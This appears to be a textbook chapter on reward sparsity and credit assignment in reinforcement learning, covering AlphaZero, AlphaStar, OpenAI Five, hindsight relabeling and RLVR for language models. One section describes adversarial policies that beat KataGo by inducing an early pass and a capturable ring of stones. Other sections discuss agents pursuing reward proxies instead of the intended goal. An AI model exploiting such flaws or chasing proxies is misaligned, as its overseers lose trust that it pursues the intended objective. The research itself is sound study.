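DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion by five games to none. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo was trained. A policy network first learned from human games to predict expert players' moves, so self-play could start from competent play instead of random moves. The network then improved by playing against itself, with the result of each game as its reward. A separate value network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, a search program looked ahead through possible continuations, using a policy network to decide which moves to examine and the value network to judge the resulting positions.

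AlphaGo Zero learned without the human games, and AlphaZero extended its method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero started with random weights and was given only the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). For each position, its single network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move in training, the program ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It then picked a move at random, with probability proportional to how often the simulations had tried it.

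At the end of a game, the result z was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

for each position, plus a penalty on large weights. Here π(a) is move a's share of the simulations. The first term trains the value to predict the result, and the second trains the network's move probabilities to match the search.

This second term greatly reduces the credit assignment problem. The basic policy gradient would strengthen every move the winner made, including the blunders. AlphaZero's search compares different moves from the same position, so it can favor a better move even when the program played a worse one and went on to win.

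Until its network is trained, AlphaZero can get reliable evaluations only from the rules of the game. Suppose it is AlphaZero's turn in a chess position where one move gives checkmate. Whenever a simulation tries that move, the program applies the rules, finds that the game is over and records a 1. The untrained network rates the positions after other moves more or less arbitrarily, say near 0. The search therefore tries the checkmate repeatedly, and training makes the network more likely to play it.

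Training also raises the network's value for that position. A later search that starts a few moves earlier then only has to reach a position the network rates as winning, rather than the checkmate itself. Over millions of games, information about which positions lead to a win spreads back to the opening. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the chess program that had won the 2016 computer championship, after four hours of training, and then played a 100-game match against it without losing a game.

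Part of AlphaZero's objective is therefore built in. Its designers wrote the code that recognizes the end of a game, scores it and favors moves with a high expected result, and training doesn't change that code. In the maze example, an agent had an objective in the strongest sense if it represented the objective and used it to plan. AlphaZero does both, but largely because its designers programmed it to.

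The program's objective is partly in its code and partly in its network. If the scoring rule in the code were reversed, the program would immediately start trying to lose in positions where its search reached the end of the game. Farther from the end, it would still rely on values the network had learned under the old rule, so it would keep trying to win until training changed those values.

The learned part is also specific to one game. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well. The procedure for learning and searching, including its instruction to prefer winning, carries over from game to game.

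### AlphaStar and human build orders

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, with only a partial view of the opponent. Vinyals and colleagues explain why exploration is hard in this game with the example of an agent that already fights well with ground units. When it first builds aircraft, it does worse because it doesn't know how to use them. To reach a larger reward, it has to get through this period of worse results, but it is very unlikely to discover by chance the thousands of steps needed to build and use aircraft well.

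AlphaStar began by learning to predict human players' actions in 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of human players. The researchers also extracted each player's build order (the first 20 buildings and units) and a summary of what the player made over the whole game. They often gave the network this information as an extra input, so it learned to carry out many different strategies on request.

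AlphaStar then trained with an undiscounted reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training also penalized it for departing from the imitation network's action probabilities. In some games it also received a human build order and earned extra reward for following it closely. An agent told to build aircraft therefore practices using them, even if it would win more often without them.

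During training, AlphaStar's value network received information about the opponent's units that the agent itself did not have. This made the network's estimates less noisy and so improved credit assignment. In a test against fixed opponents, withholding this information from the value network reduced the agent's average win rate from 82% to 22%.

Vinyals and colleagues replaced plain self-play with a league of opponents to keep the agents from cycling through the same strategies. The main agents played themselves and earlier members of the league, playing more often against those they found hard to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The researchers saved almost 900 copies of the main agents and exploiters as new opponents. After 44 days, the main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players.

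The researchers also measured how much the human games mattered, using shorter training on one map with a simpler league. The ratings in the table can be compared with those of the game's built-in computer players, which scored 418 at the "Very Easy" level and 603 at the "Elite" level. A player that does nothing scored 0.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
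| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from imitation | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders as well | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human games did worse than the "Very Easy" player, even though it trained largely through self-play, so an equal opponent evidently isn't enough. Two beginners can each win half their games without learning much about good strategy, and in StarCraft they may not even finish their games, since winning requires destroying every enemy building. The agent might have done better with more training, but human games made a very large difference with this amount of training.

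Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation policy scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone. Keeping the agent close to human play throughout that training added another 380. The human games therefore gave the agent a good starting policy and also kept it from abandoning strategies it had not yet learned to use well.

### OpenAI Five and its table of rewards

In Dota 2, each player controls a character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. OpenAI Five learned without imitating human games, but its designers used their knowledge of Dota 2 to give it many intermediate rewards. The table lists some of them.

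| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying one of the outermost towers | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | The hero who gains them |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |

The Dota agents received a reward of −0.6 for killing an enemy hero. A kill also brings gold and experience, which were rewarded separately, so the designers subtracted 0.6 to keep the total reward for a kill from being too high.

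In the table, destroying a barracks earns more reward than winning the game. However, the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each 10 minutes that had passed. Heroes become much more powerful during a game, so without this adjustment the large rewards of the final minutes would have dominated training. After 45 minutes, destroying a barracks earned only 0.6, while winning still earned 5.

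The designers also made the rewards zero-sum by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own. If a hero earned 2 points while the enemy heroes averaged 1.5, its final reward was 0.5. Without this step, two copies of the agent could both have earned high rewards by collecting gold without fighting.

A team of five has an additional credit assignment problem, because a hero may receive a reward for something a teammate did. Berner and colleagues controlled this with a setting they called team spirit, τ. A hero who earned ρᵢ while the team averaged ρ̄ received

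rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 5 points and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 1. With team spirit (τ) at 0.3, that hero receives 3.8 and each teammate receives 0.3. With τ at 1, all five receive 1. OpenAI Five started at 0.3, which gave heroes clearer credit for their own actions while they learned to fight. It ended at 1, so that only the team's total mattered. In smaller experiments, a τ of 0 worked best at the beginning, but 0.5 soon did better.

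The discount factor γ also changed during training. Berner and colleagues express it as a time horizon, H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds of game time between decisions. The table gives the weight of a reward 45 minutes away at each horizon.

| Horizon | Where it was in use | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Start of OpenAI Five's training | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 3 minutes | Smaller experiments | 0.0000003 |
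| 14 minutes | End of OpenAI Five's training | 0.04 |
| 1 hour | Experiment with a reward only for the result | 0.47 |

At first, the eventual win had almost no direct influence on how the agent played the opening. Gold, fights and towers determined what it learned there, and winning mattered more as the horizon grew. When Berner and colleagues trained a skilled agent further with longer horizons, it won more often, up to the longest horizon they tried, 6 to 12 minutes.

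OpenAI also trained a Dota agent with no intermediate rewards, only a reward for winning or losing. It learned much more slowly but reached a rating of 155, well above the roughly 100 of a program with hand-written rules. It coordinated fights well near the end of a game and played less effectively at the beginning, as one would expect if credit spreads backward from the result. The experiment was too small to show how good such an agent could become, but it does show that self-play made it possible to learn Dota from the win/loss reward alone, and that the intermediate rewards mainly sped up learning.

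The full system beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although its opponents abandoned many of them.

### Winning or gaining territory

AlphaGo Zero was built to maximize the probability of winning, according to Silver and colleagues. Because the player with more territory wins in Go, an agent might instead learn to gain as much territory as possible. This proxy and the intended objective differ when a player is ahead. Suppose one move gives an 85% chance of winning, usually by 20 points, and another gives a 95% chance of winning by half a point. AlphaGo Zero should choose the second. Go players noticed AlphaGo making this trade, giving up points late in games it was winning.

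Such moves are good evidence that AlphaGo was not simply maximizing territory. They are weaker evidence that its networks had learned to pursue winning, because the search chose moves by their estimated chance of winning. Similar positions also come up constantly in self-play, so these moves don't show what the program would pursue in unfamiliar situations.

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar don't use search, so any planning toward a win has to happen inside their networks. Berner and colleagues looked for signs of it by training small extra networks to make predictions from OpenAI Five's internal memory. One set predicted which enemy buildings each hero would soon help destroy. In the first game against the world champions, the prediction rose for two heroes attacking a tower and fell back to zero when opponents chased them away.

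Training these predictors did not change the main network, so the information was already in its memory. As with the maze agent's encoding of the exit, researchers would have to intervene to show that the network used this information to plan, for example by changing the memory and checking whether the heroes switched targets.

### The ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

The most serious doubts about what Go programs have learned come from experiments on KataGo, an open-source program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents specifically to beat it. These adversaries began with random weights, and their reward was also sparse because a beginner almost never beats KataGo. The researchers therefore trained them against early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved to stronger versions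 as they began to win.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. The game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. After the researchers blocked this attack, they trained a second adversary, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to play far better than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million. Yet human amateurs can beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program.

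KataGo's moves in these defeats are consistent with trying to win but badly misjudging the position, much like a maze agent that plans a route to the exit using a wrong map. For most of a losing game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. An agent with a different objective might play losing moves while correctly predicting that it would lose. More search also makes KataGo harder to beat, because it detects the capture earlier.

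The error still matters for the objective, because beyond the reach of its search, KataGo picks moves that lead to positions its value network rates highly. Those ratings nearly always matched the real chance of winning in self-play, but they don't when there is a ring. The ratings are a proxy in that limited sense, but unlike with the targets in CoastRunners, the real result replaces them once the search reaches it.

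KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's self-play games from positions with rings. The new versions learned to beat the original adversary almost every time. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new adversary that used a larger ring with a different shape. It won 56% of games against a defended version that examined about 65,000 positions per move.

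Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of alternately training KataGo and its adversary. The resulting program did well against the attacks it had trained on, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at the same high level of search. A program using a different type of neural network, the vision transformer, was also vulnerable and lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be the cause. An agent has little reason to explore when its opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way, so both copies can make the same error. If neither exploits the rings, the win rate stays near one half and the error never shows up in the results. Self-play helps an agent find a first reward, but it does not guarantee that the agent will encounter the situations where a proxy fails.

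A league with exploiters, like AlphaStar's, is a plausible remedy, and both groups of researchers recommend trying training against a varied population. But AlphaStar's results don't establish that such a league works. Its human opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues note that their test did not directly measure how well it would hold up against people who played it repeatedly.

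### Traces of intermediate rewards and human play

OpenAI Five's intermediate rewards affected what it learned during training. At one point, all five heroes stayed together on one of the map's three main paths and fought anyone who came. This earned more in the short term but gave up the resources on the other paths. The designers added a penalty for leaving assigned paths, although a later experiment suggested the penalty had made little difference.

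The Dota agents also had trouble learning to fight Roshan, a powerful monster that attacks neither team unless provoked. Early agents always lost to it and learned to stay away, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they no longer tried. The designers solved this by giving Roshan a random amount of health in training, so that even a weak agent could sometimes kill it. Like starting *Montezuma's Revenge* near the end of a recording, this let agents earn the reward before they had mastered the full task.

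Early versions also favored large group fights over gathering resources. The final agent gathered resources when it was behind, but it still relied heavily on group fights. Berner and colleagues think the intermediate rewards probably influenced its style. This is hard to establish from style alone, since fighting in groups may be a good way to win.

More direct evidence came by accident, when a team member looking into a failed change to the network found that setting 128 of its learned numbers to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against the unmodified version. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because the total reward stayed about the same. With the zero-sum adjustment, a win is worth 5 and a loss −5, so raising the win rate from 50% to 55% adds only 0.5 to the average reward, as much as a lead of about 83 gold early in the game. If they are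 right, the agent was optimizing its table of rewards, and a policy that won more often had no advantage if it earned about the same total.

AlphaStar shows traces of human play. Its interface let it select units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than a human can, and aim more precisely than a human at places outside its current view. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, which they attribute to its learning from human games. A reward only for winning would give an agent no reason to hold back. But AlphaStar was penalized throughout training for departing from human play, so its restraint was part of what training rewarded and does not show that a habit can survive after its reward is gone.

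## Robot arms and bit strings trained by relabeling failed attempts

Self-play gives an agent opponents it can sometimes beat, but a robot arm learning to push a box to a mark on a table has no opponent, and nearly all of its early attempts leave the box somewhere else. Each of those attempts still shows how to push the box to where it ended up. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) based a training method on this in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. They compare it to learning from a hockey shot that misses the net on the right, which would have scored if the net had been farther to the right.

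The method, known as HER, trains a goal-conditioned policy, which receives a goal as part of its input. Suppose the agent aims at goal A and ends in state B. The program stores every step of the episode in a memory, along with goal A and the reward for each step. It then stores the same steps again with B as the goal and the rewards recalculated, so the failed attempt at A also counts as a successful attempt at B. The program trains the agent on random samples from this memory.

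Relabeling works because the goal affects the agent's choices but not how the environment responds to them. The agent was pursuing the original goal when it acted, so the learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions a different policy chose. Q-learning and DQN are both off-policy.

### A four-bit example

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the method on strings of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent loses a point per step until the string matches a random target. An episode lasts n flips. Suppose the string starts at 0000, the target is 1011, and the agent makes the four flips in the table.

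| Action | String afterward | Reward with target 1011 | Reward with target 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip bit 2 | 0100 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 4 | 0101 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 2 | 0001 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 3 | 0011 | −1 | 0 |

With the original target, every reward is −1, so the rewards don't distinguish good flips from bad ones. Relabeling the target changes the last flip's reward to 0. Q-learning then raises its value estimate for flipping bit 3 when the string is 0001 and the target is 0011, and later updates pass this value back to the earlier flips.

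The agent can learn a shorter route than the one it took. Flipping bit 2 on and off wasted two moves, so this route to 0011 has a total reward of −3, while flipping only bits 3 and 4 would total −1. Once other episodes have supplied the direct route, the agent prefers it. Because the network sees both the string and the target, it can also learn the general rule of flipping a bit that differs from the target. That rule works even for 1011, which the agent has never reached.

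DQN solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 bits with it. An episode visits at most 14 of the 8,192 possible strings at 13 bits, and at most 51 of about a quadrillion at 50 bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that novelty bonuses would not close this gap because there are far too many strings to visit.

The task resembles the lock with 20 switches, except that here the agent can see the combination. Relabeling could teach an agent to set that lock's switches in any pattern, but it couldn't teach the agent which pattern opens the lock.

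### One network for many goals

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the form of network that makes this possible. Unlike an ordinary value function, which covers one fixed goal, a universal value function V(s, g) takes the goal g as input along with the state s. A single network therefore covers many goals and can apply what it learns about one goal to similar goals. In one design, two separate networks convert the state and the goal into lists of numbers, and the dot product of the lists gives the value.

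Schaul and colleagues tested how far this generalizes by training such a network on the correct values for goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, then giving it goals in the fourth. On a scale where random moves score 0% and the best policy scores 100%, it scored 24%, even though its training had included the fourth room's squares as states. It did better on new goals scattered among the training goals.

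A universal value function does not make rewards more frequent. An agent that never reaches any of the goals it is given still has no successes to learn from until relabeling supplies some.

### Pushing, sliding and lifting

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a target on a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a target in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to the target.

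The learning algorithm, DDPG (an off-policy method for continuous movements), solved none of the tasks without relabeling. A count-based novelty bonus led to some progress, but only on sliding. With relabeling, the arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly. The best version relabeled each step with four or eight positions the object reached later in the same episode, and was the only one to master sliding.

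The researchers also helped exploration in the lifting task by starting half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if some targets were on the table.

Shaped rewards based on the object's distance from the target did much worse. The arm failed all three tasks with every such reward Andrychowicz and colleagues tried, with or without relabeling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, since a clumsy push usually moved the box the wrong way and reduced the reward. The researchers tried only simple formulas and note that others had succeeded with more elaborate ones, including a brick-stacking project that used five carefully weighted terms.

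Relabeling also helped when the target was the same in every episode, but the arm learned faster with varied targets. The researchers therefore recommend training on many goals even when only one matters. The lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials when transferred to a physical robot. It succeeded in all five after retraining with noise added to its observations.

### One distant goal and no reward

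Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, went further and removed the reward. They gave a simulated arm one observation of the desired final state, such as a block in the left-hand bin, and had it pursue that goal in every episode. Random movement never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of any of their arm tasks.

Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains two networks. One converts a state s and action a into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and the other converts a possible future state g into a list ψ(g). Training raises the dot product of the lists when g really came later in the same episode, and lowers it for states drawn at random from memory. After training, the dot product approximates

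φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g)

where p(g | s, a) is the probability of reaching g after taking action a in state s, with later arrivals discounted, and p(g) is how common g is overall. The policy learns to choose actions that score highly for its goal. As with relabeling, every state the agent visits serves as an example of how to reach that state.

On average, the arm first put a lid on a box after 3,197 attempts, moved a block between bins after 9,329 and inserted a peg after 15,895. Before any success, it learned to move its hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. It also did things with no obvious use, such as flipping the lid over. It learned less well when people supplied a range of easy and hard goals. A standard off-policy algorithm rarely reached the goal, even with dense rewards or hindsight experience replay (HER).

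"A single goal" describes how the agent collected its experience. When updating the policy, Liu and colleagues used many goals drawn from the states the agent had visited. Performance was worse when they used only the one distant goal for updates.

Liu and colleagues could not explain why their agent explored so well. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. It proves, under an assumption about how the two networks align, that the policy maximizes a discounted sum of ψ(s) · ψ(g), the similarity between each state it visits and the goal. The method therefore creates its own dense reward. At first this similarity is high for nearly every state. It then falls for states on failed routes, so the agent moves on to places it hasn't tried, much as R-max does. After the first success, the similarity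 rises for states along the successful route, and the agent returns to them.

To test this, Bastankhah and colleagues moved a partly trained agent closer to the goal in a maze. The agent headed for the nearest region that resembled the goal in its representations, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. They also gave a patch of floor in another room the same representation as the goal. The agent then visited that room much more often, and detoured to the patch even in episodes where it reached the real goal. When they gave a room the opposite representation to the goal's, the agent avoided it.

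This kind of intervention can show whether an encoding functions as a goal, and here the encoding does. The result also shows that the agent pursues whatever its network represents as similar to the goal, a proxy that becomes accurate only with experience.

### Reaching farther goals

Network depth affects how good that proxy is. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with networks of 4 to 1,024 layers. In a maze where the agent has to start by moving away from the goal, the 4-layer network gave high values to places that were close to the goal in straight-line distance, even if they were behind a wall. The 64-layer network's values followed the path through the maze.

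In another test, the researchers trained agents only on goals up to 3 units away, then gave them goals up to about 6 units away, around a wall. The 4-layer network reached only the easiest goal, at 4 units, while the 64-layer network sometimes reached the hardest. Training on near goals can help an agent reach more distant ones, but how much it helps depends on the network.

Whether deeper networks help also depends on the learning method. Wang and colleagues found that depth brought little or no benefit to agents trained with HER. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a second method that benefits from depth, with particularly strong results in mazes.

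### Relabeling instructions

Relabeling is harder when a robot follows written instructions, because identifying which instruction an attempt satisfied is harder than reading off the position of a box. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to describe what the robot did in a video of a failed attempt. If the robot was supposed to put a green container in a bowl but put a roll of tape there instead, the new instruction is to put the tape in the bowl. The vision-language model then evaluates the whole group of attempts against the new instruction, and GRPO trains on the results.

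In one simulated task, closing a microwave, the starting policy never succeeded and ordinary GRPO made no progress. With relabeling, success reached 60% after 60 training steps. The relabeled attempts included putting a mug in the microwave and pulling its door open. On a physical arm, 160 attempts with relabeling raised success from 0% to 56%, compared with 22% for GRPO alone.

GRPO is on-policy, so it needs a correction when relabeling changes the instruction. The exact correction is the product of the probability ratios for all steps so far, and in long episodes its median was about 2 × 10⁻¹². Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, which introduces some bias but keeps the signal usable.

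Relabeling failed attempts also works for language agents. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers but picks one slightly over the price limit. The same work would be correct if the request had set a higher limit. Ding used one language model to write new requests that fit failed runs and a second to check them, then trained agents to imitate the relabeled runs along with successful ones. On new web and tool-use tasks, this raised success by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successful runs alone. Human raters judged about 97% of the new requests on web tasks to be accurate.

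Other researchers change the attempt as well as the goal. In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (2025), a language model uses what the agent saw to look for other goals the agent could have reached, and writes a route to each. Ding got better results by leaving the attempt unchanged, and warns that rewriting it can amplify errors in reasoning.

### Whether goals are separable from competence

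The robot arm can push a box to any point on the table using one set of weights, and changing its goal only requires changing the target coordinates in its input. One could argue from this that goals are separable from competence, since the weights contain the skill, the input contains the goal, and the same skill could serve any goal. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that such combinations are possible, whereas these agents would be trained examples of them.

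The argument assumes that the policy uses its goal input. HER encourages this by replaying the same step with several goals, so a network that ignored the goal would make large errors. Training robot models to imitate demonstrations may not encourage them to use the goal. *LangForce* (2026) found that a robot model trained without instructions succeeded at 44.6% of tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them, because the scene usually showed which task to do. *APT* (2026) proves that if the scene leaves at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction, ignoring the instruction raises the best achievable training loss by at most ε.

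Even when the instruction affects behavior, it may select a familiar location rather than the requested object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) moved objects from their usual places and changed the instructions. Three models went to the location of the scene's original task. A family of other models went to where the requested object had been during training, although a different object was there now.

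The agents are also better at some goals than others. The maze network scored 24% in the untrained room, and the shallow network failed at distant goals, so their skill generalizes only partly beyond the goals used in training.

The input also can't express every goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues defined goals as positions of an object, and wrote the function that reads the achieved goal from a state. An object's position can't express a goal such as keeping the arm from scratching the table. Schaul and colleagues defined the goals for the game *Ms. Pac-Man* as the screen positions of pellets, and say that they "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from". Written instructions can express far more goals, but relabeling then depends on a judge that can recognize when an attempt has satisfied an instruction.

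Many objectives aren't states to reach. An agent trying to earn as much money as possible may end an episode with $40. Relabeling can count this as success at earning $40, but no amount counts as success at earning as much as possible. An objective such as never lying concerns the whole episode rather than its final state. A universal value function could in principle take a description of any reward function as its goal, so this limit comes mainly from relabeling. Even an instruction to reach a state doesn't specify whether the agent should stay there, and *Survival Reinforcement Learning* had to add an explicit incentive to stay.

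### When success was luck

Relabeling can also teach the wrong skill. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) gives the agent an extra action that sends it to a random state and freezes it there. HER learns to choose this action every time, because relabeling counts each jump as a successful way of reaching the state where the agent landed.

Suppose there are 100 squares and the agent jumps 10,000 times, each time with a random goal. About 100 of the jumps aim at a particular square, B, and one of them lands there. Across all 10,000 jumps, about 100 land on B, and relabeling stores each of these as a success at reaching B. The memory therefore contains about 101 successes in 200 attempts at B, although the true chance is 1 in 100.

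Blier and Ollivier prove that this bias disappears if actions have fixed results and the agent can reach every goal from every state. With fixed results, an action that once led to B will lead there again. This helps explain why HER did so well with simulated arms. *USHER* (2022) corrects the bias by reweighting the samples, which raised success in several environments with random outcomes.

The bias could also affect language agents, because the websites and people they work with don't always respond the same way. Ding's judges check whether a run satisfied the new request, but not whether the same actions would satisfy it again. Xu and colleagues discard attempts that contain only accidental motion, which removes some lucky outcomes.

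### The goal comes from outside

When these methods work, they instill a disposition to pursue whatever goal appears in the input. The arm acts on targets it has not seen before, which success on its training targets alone could not establish. The same skill can therefore serve many goals, at least goals of the kind the designers provided for.

This leaves open which goal an agent would acquire if it were not given one as input, as in the maze with the exit always in the top right corner. Liu and colleagues trained an agent without reward, but their result does not settle the question, because they chose the agent's distant goal and supplied it in every episode.

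## Language models trained on problems they almost never solve

Like the goal-conditioned robot arm, a language model receives its task as input, in its prompt. The arm began with random movements, but pretraining gives a language model a starting policy that sometimes succeeds. A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so reinforcement learning would have almost no successes to reinforce. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how well Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, performs after pretraining. On its first attempt, it solves 64.5% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 7.4% of the problems from AIME 2025.

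Reward can still be very sparse on harder problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts (0.99⁸) contain no success, and GRPO learns nothing from them. A training run that goes through its problems 20 times makes 160 attempts at each. Unless the model improves, it will fail all 160 attempts on about a fifth of the problems with a 1% success rate and about 85% of those with a 0.1% success rate.

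Problems that a model almost never solves are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics training set. It failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems.

### More often or for the first time

Training on answers that a program can check, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), makes models better at mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or only makes existing ones more frequent. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, pass@k is

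1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is therefore the ordinary success rate, while pass@256 indicates whether the model can find a solution at all when it has many tries.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with no success | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 2.5% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. Given enough attempts, the original model solved more problems than the trained one. Sampling 32 attempts per problem in training instead of 8 helped slightly but did not reverse this.

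Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions because training can make some problems easier for the model and others harder. Suppose a model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 21% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, which researchers call sharpening. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) supports this view with an experiment in which the original model generated text, but the trained model's preferred token was used wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. The combined model recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy and had a higher pass@256 than the trained model. Most of the benefit of training therefore came from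 a few token choices. But those choices can separate success from failure, as at the forks of the maze, and the original model did not reliably make them by itself.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so no correct answer is strictly impossible for it. Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold for counting an ability as absent, such as no success in 256 attempts.

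Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it concentrates the model's probability on fewer solutions. They call this overtraining and argue that it hides real gains because it makes the model lose rare solutions to other problems.

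Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems and tracked its performance on 265 test problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of them at least once in 256 attempts. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 test problems that the original model could solve.

Many of the gains may be luck, since a model that very rarely solves a problem can fail it 256 times and then succeed once without having changed. Only 27 of the 70 gained problems had two or more correct attempts. Three had at least five, which the researchers calculate would happen by chance about 3% of the time or less. The losses are better supported, because 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five correct attempts before training.

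In another experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder tests. GRPO would have given no learning signal here, because it scores each answer relative to the rest of its group, but this method penalized every wrong answer regardless of the others. Training could therefore make the sampled wrong answers less likely without any information about which answer was right. The model could also already solve many of these problems occasionally, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time often fails all eight attempts but almost always succeeds at least once in 256.

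A rise in pass@256 does not settle the dispute either. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested a model with 1 billion weights at 13 points during RLVR. On grade-school arithmetic, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as sharpening, since the model could already solve nearly all the problems. By Yue and colleagues' measure, however, a higher pass@256 would count as an expansion of the model's abilities. The result is weak evidence for either interpretation, because the increase in pass@256 amounts to about three of 128 problems and the model had already had 200 steps of reinforcement learning at the first measurement.

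Their main evidence for sharpening comes from the network's internal activity. They inserted arithmetic errors into solutions and trained small classifiers to detect the errors from that activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at all 13 points, which suggests that training did not change how the model represents such errors. But a model could acquire a new ability by using the same representations differently.

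### How familiar steps can make a new task possible

Both sides can be partly right if training improves steps the model already knows and a task requires many of them. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the difficulty of such tasks the multiplicative barrier. The arithmetic is the same as in the maze of forks. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole task 0.24% of the time, and will probably fail all of 128 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 70%, it solves the task 17% of the time.

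Wang and colleagues tested this with four artificial symbol systems, including encrypted numbers and knitting instructions. They used GRPO to train several models only on single operations, then tested them on problems requiring two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterward. The average success rate on these problems was about 60%.

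Such large changes are much better evidence of new abilities than one success in 256 attempts. However, training avoided the sparse reward of the longer problems because the models could earn reward for each single operation. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered.

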